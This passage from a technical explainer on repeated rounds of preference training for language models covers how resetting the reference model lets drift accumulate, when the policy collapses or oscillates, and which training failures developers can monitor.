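Many developers run preference training in rounds, sampling fresh responses from the latest policy, labelling them and training again. They often also make the latest policy the new reference model. When they do, every pair starts the next round with an implicit margin of zero, even if the previous round satisfied the same comparison.

The target therefore limits drift only within a round. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 10 nats per round, so if the same comparison returns in ten rounds, each with a new reference model, the gap between the two responses can widen by 100 nats. If the developer keeps the original reference model, the gap can widen by only 10 nats in total, unless updates on other pairs widen it further.

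Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated training with IPO, which also has a finite target. They assume that each round finds the exact optimum. The policy in the next round is then

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(i) = \alpha \log \pi_t(i) + (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(i) + b\,w_t(i) + \text{constant},$$

where $w_t(i)$ is the average probability that response $i$ beats a response sampled for comparison. The coefficient $b$ sets the strength of each update, so it works in the opposite direction to $\beta$ in DPO. At $\alpha = 0$ the reference model never changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is always the latest policy. The constant makes the probabilities sum to one.

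A case with two responses shows how the policy can collapse onto one answer. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, the original reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and $b = 1$. Their average win probabilities always differ by 0.3, whatever mix of the two the developer samples. Each round therefore adds 0.3 to the log odds of A, and $\alpha$ determines how much of the earlier gain remains.

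| $\alpha$ | A's probability after 1 round | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 88% | 95% |
| 1 | 57% | 95% | 100% |

Each round has only a mild effect, but with $\alpha = 1$ the policy ends up never giving the answer that 20% of people prefer. Chen and colleagues prove that with $\alpha = 1$ the policy also collapses onto the top response for larger sets of responses with a clear ranking. For smaller $\alpha$, it comes closer to collapse as $b\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows, where $\lambda$ is the share of comparison responses that come from the latest policy.

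Sampling from a better policy also makes each update distinguish more strongly between good responses. Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 1, 0 and −4. If the developer samples all three equally, the top two differ by 0.16 in average win probability. If the policy has stopped producing the worst response and produces the other two equally often, they differ by 0.23. The top two both beat the worst response almost every time, so comparisons with it do little to show which of them is better.

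Preferences that form a cycle can make the policy oscillate instead. Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that a policy near equal probabilities keeps oscillating if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{(0.3\,b\lambda)^2}{3} > 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and all responses sampled from the latest policy ($\lambda = 1$), the policy oscillates when the update strength $b$ exceeds 5. Drawing half of the responses from a fixed source raises this limit to 10. With $\alpha = 1$, any positive $b$ causes oscillation as long as some responses come from the latest policy. A separate theorem guarantees that the policy settles if $\alpha = 0.5$ and $b\lambda$ is below about 1.9.

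They checked these predictions on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings of responses on several qualities. They simulated 3,000 rounds for 118 sets of four responses whose preferences formed cycles and 4,924 sets with a clear ranking. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $b\lambda$ increased oscillation in the sets with cycles and concentrated the policy in the sets with a clear ranking. The simulations updated probabilities for four responses and did not fine-tune a language model. A parallel analysis of DPO led to the same qualitative conclusions.

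The analysis does not cover hinge losses, but a hinge loss whose reference model changes every round shares the feature that causes drift to accumulate, since each round measures its target from a new starting point. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model partly anchored to the original reference model, mixing in older responses and making smaller updates.

### What to monitor

The loss and the share of skipped pairs cannot reveal most of these failures, so a developer needs further measurements.

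| Failure | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Error rate in hand-checked samples of active pairs and of all pairs | Far more errors among active pairs |
| Premature satisfaction | Share of skipped pairs in which the policy gives the loser the higher log-probability | A large share that does not shrink |
| Conflict pairs | Length, correctness or safety of fresh answers, and the share of conflicts among active pairs | The cost rises as conflicts make up more of the active pairs |
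| Falling likelihoods | Log-likelihoods of held-out winners, losers and unrelated responses | All three fall while the margin grows |
| Faulty labels | Quality of fresh answers by a test or judge independent of the labels | Quality falls while more pairs reach the target |
| Repeated rounds | Variety of answers, and KL divergence from the original reference model | Variety shrinks every round, or the policy swings between answers |

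Hand-checking does not require many pairs. In the example with 280 active pairs, a random sample of 50 of them would contain about 18 wrong labels, compared with about 5 in the same number drawn from the whole dataset. That difference is large enough to see despite chance variation. The reviewers should not know the recorded label, since it could influence their judgement.

Measuring premature satisfaction takes almost no extra compute, because training already computes the log-probabilities. A developer should count the affected pairs using both total and per-token log-probabilities. If most of the pairs flagged by the totals disappear after division by length, they were flagged mainly because the winners were longer, and HyPO's change would push the policy to correct a difference in length.

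Liu and Yan estimate the harm from conflict pairs every 500 steps using responses already in the dataset, so they don't need to generate new text. This estimate can miss a policy's shift toward long or incorrect responses outside the data, so the developer should also generate and score new answers to a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint.

A winner's likelihood can fall in a useful run too, so the unrelated responses help to interpret the fall. In the Pythia-410M runs, DPO and the gated version differed much more clearly on these responses than in the gap between winner and loser.

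For repeated rounds, the developer should measure variety by drawing several answers to each prompt, using the same prompts every round. Measuring KL divergence only from the latest reference model would hide accumulated drift, because the divergence resets to zero at the start of each round.
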